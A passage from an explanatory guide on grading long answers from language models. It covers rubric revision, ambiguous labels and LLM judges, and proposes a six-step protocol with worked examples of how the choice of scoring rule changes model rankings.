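The rubrics covered every criticism about the goal and nearly all the weaknesses a reviewer would raise, so drift was a small problem for what they were meant to measure. They did much worse on overall quality. One scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric had two criteria for this, but the automatic grader marked both as met because the paper discussed many earlier methods. Adding another criterion would not have fixed this,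 because the grader applied the existing ones incorrectly.

The perfect result on the first question is less impressive than it looks. No paper in the benchmark met all of its research criteria, so the study provides little evidence about whether the rubrics would recognise a success. It also started from the scientists' criticisms, which can reveal missing criteria but not unnecessary ones. The scientists were experts who had written the original papers and had thought about the follow-up, so a grader with a vaguer idea of a good answer would probably need to revise more.

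When someone finds a gap in the criteria after the freeze, the safest course is to keep the original score, add the new criterion to a second version of the criteria, and apply that version to every answer. Readers can then see how much the change affected the scores. Applying it only to the answer that revealed the gap would penalise one model for a mistake that others may also have made.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to show the model the grading criteria. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents received all the conditions in advance, so they could not fail because of a hidden requirement. Goel and colleagues showed the rubric only to the judge, which makes it harder for a model to write to the criteria but can penalise a good plan for omitting something nobody requested. Either policy is defensible, but a comparison is fair only if every model gets the same information.

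### Claims with more than one reasonable label

A fixed rule can still force a grader to choose between two reasonable labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study on rating indeterminacy, examines what happens when researchers choose an LLM judge by comparing it with human ratings. These ratings are usually collected by forced choice, in which each person picks one label. The alternative is a response set, in which each person marks every label they consider reasonable.

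Forced choice mixes people's views with the way they break ties. Let a be the share of graders who consider only "supported" reasonable, b the share who consider both "supported" and "unsupported" reasonable, and f the chance that someone in the second group picks "supported" when forced to choose. If nobody makes a mistake, the share who pick "supported" is

a + f · b.

Suppose 30% of graders accept only "supported", 30% accept only "unsupported" and 40% accept both. If those who accept both pick "supported" 90% of the time, 66% of all graders will pick it. If they do so only 10% of the time, 34% will. The majority verdict changes even though every grader still accepts the same labels as before.

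This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose that 60 claims in a test have only one reasonable label, and 40 others, like the ferry answer's claim about commuters, could reasonably be labeled either "supported" or "unsupported". When they have to choose one label, the human graders pick "unsupported" for all 40.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear claims | 50 | 60 |
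| "Unsupported" on the 40 open claims | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement with forced choices | 90% | 70% |
| Reasonable labels given | 90% | 100% |

Under forced choice, Judge A looks better than Judge B because it breaks ties the way the humans do, even though it makes ten mistakes and Judge B makes none.

Guerdan and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they used five commercial models to judge whether online comments were toxic. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Judging toxicity is more subjective than checking most factual claims, so the effect may be smaller in fact-checking. But it is likely to matter for implied claims, suggested causes and partly supported statements, where graders can often defend more than one rating.

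A judge that is given an extra option may not use it. Fan and colleagues let LLM judges declare a tie between two answers, but the judges rarely did so when humans had. GPT-4o did best, matching the humans on 9.2% of the comparisons they called ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese. Graders therefore need to test a judge on open cases separately from clear ones.

### A protocol for grading long answers

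The following procedure combines these safeguards. No study has tested all of them together.

1. **Write down the scoring rule and publish it with a date.** It should state which claims count, how finely to split them, which evidence to use, and how to treat filler, unsettled claims, hedges and refusals. It should also include any required facts, the formula for combining verdicts, and which score will be the main result.
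2. **Revise the rule on other answers, then freeze it.** The sample should use different questions and include several models, so that the criteria don't reflect the habits of one.
3. **Hide the model's name.** Someone who isn't grading should remove names and shuffle the answers. Graders may still recognise a model's style, so they should record any guesses. An LLM judge should not be the only grader of answers from its own family of models.
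4. **Have two people grade a sample independently.** They should mark every label they consider reasonable, and the report should give their agreement before any discussion.
5. **Publish the claims and all the counts.** These include the numbers of claims extracted, dropped, supported, contradicted and left unsettled, as well as answers with no claims.
6. **Report the result under several rules.** The rule fixed in advance gives the main score, and the others show how much it depends on debatable choices. Each comparison needs a confidence interval that treats the answer, not the claim, as the unit of data.

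For example, suppose that two models answer the same 100 questions, and the grader has listed four required facts for each question.

| Count | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Supported and relevant | 1,200 | 900 |
| Supported but filler | 300 | 60 |
| Contradicted | 200 | 180 |
| Unsettled | 300 | 60 |
| Required facts covered, out of 400 | 240 | 260 |

From these counts, anyone can calculate the scores under the main rule and the alternatives.

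| Scoring rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count every claim (main rule) | 75% | 80% |
| Leave out filler | 71% | 79% |
| Leave out unsettled claims | 88% | 84% |
| Leave out both | 86% | 83% |
| Required facts covered | 60% | 65% |

Model Y wins under the main rule, but Model X leads whenever the grader leaves out the 300 claims that the evidence could not settle. A reader who saw only one of the percentages would not know that the ranking depends on those claims. If the claims are published, someone could look for better evidence on those 300 instead of arguing about the formula.
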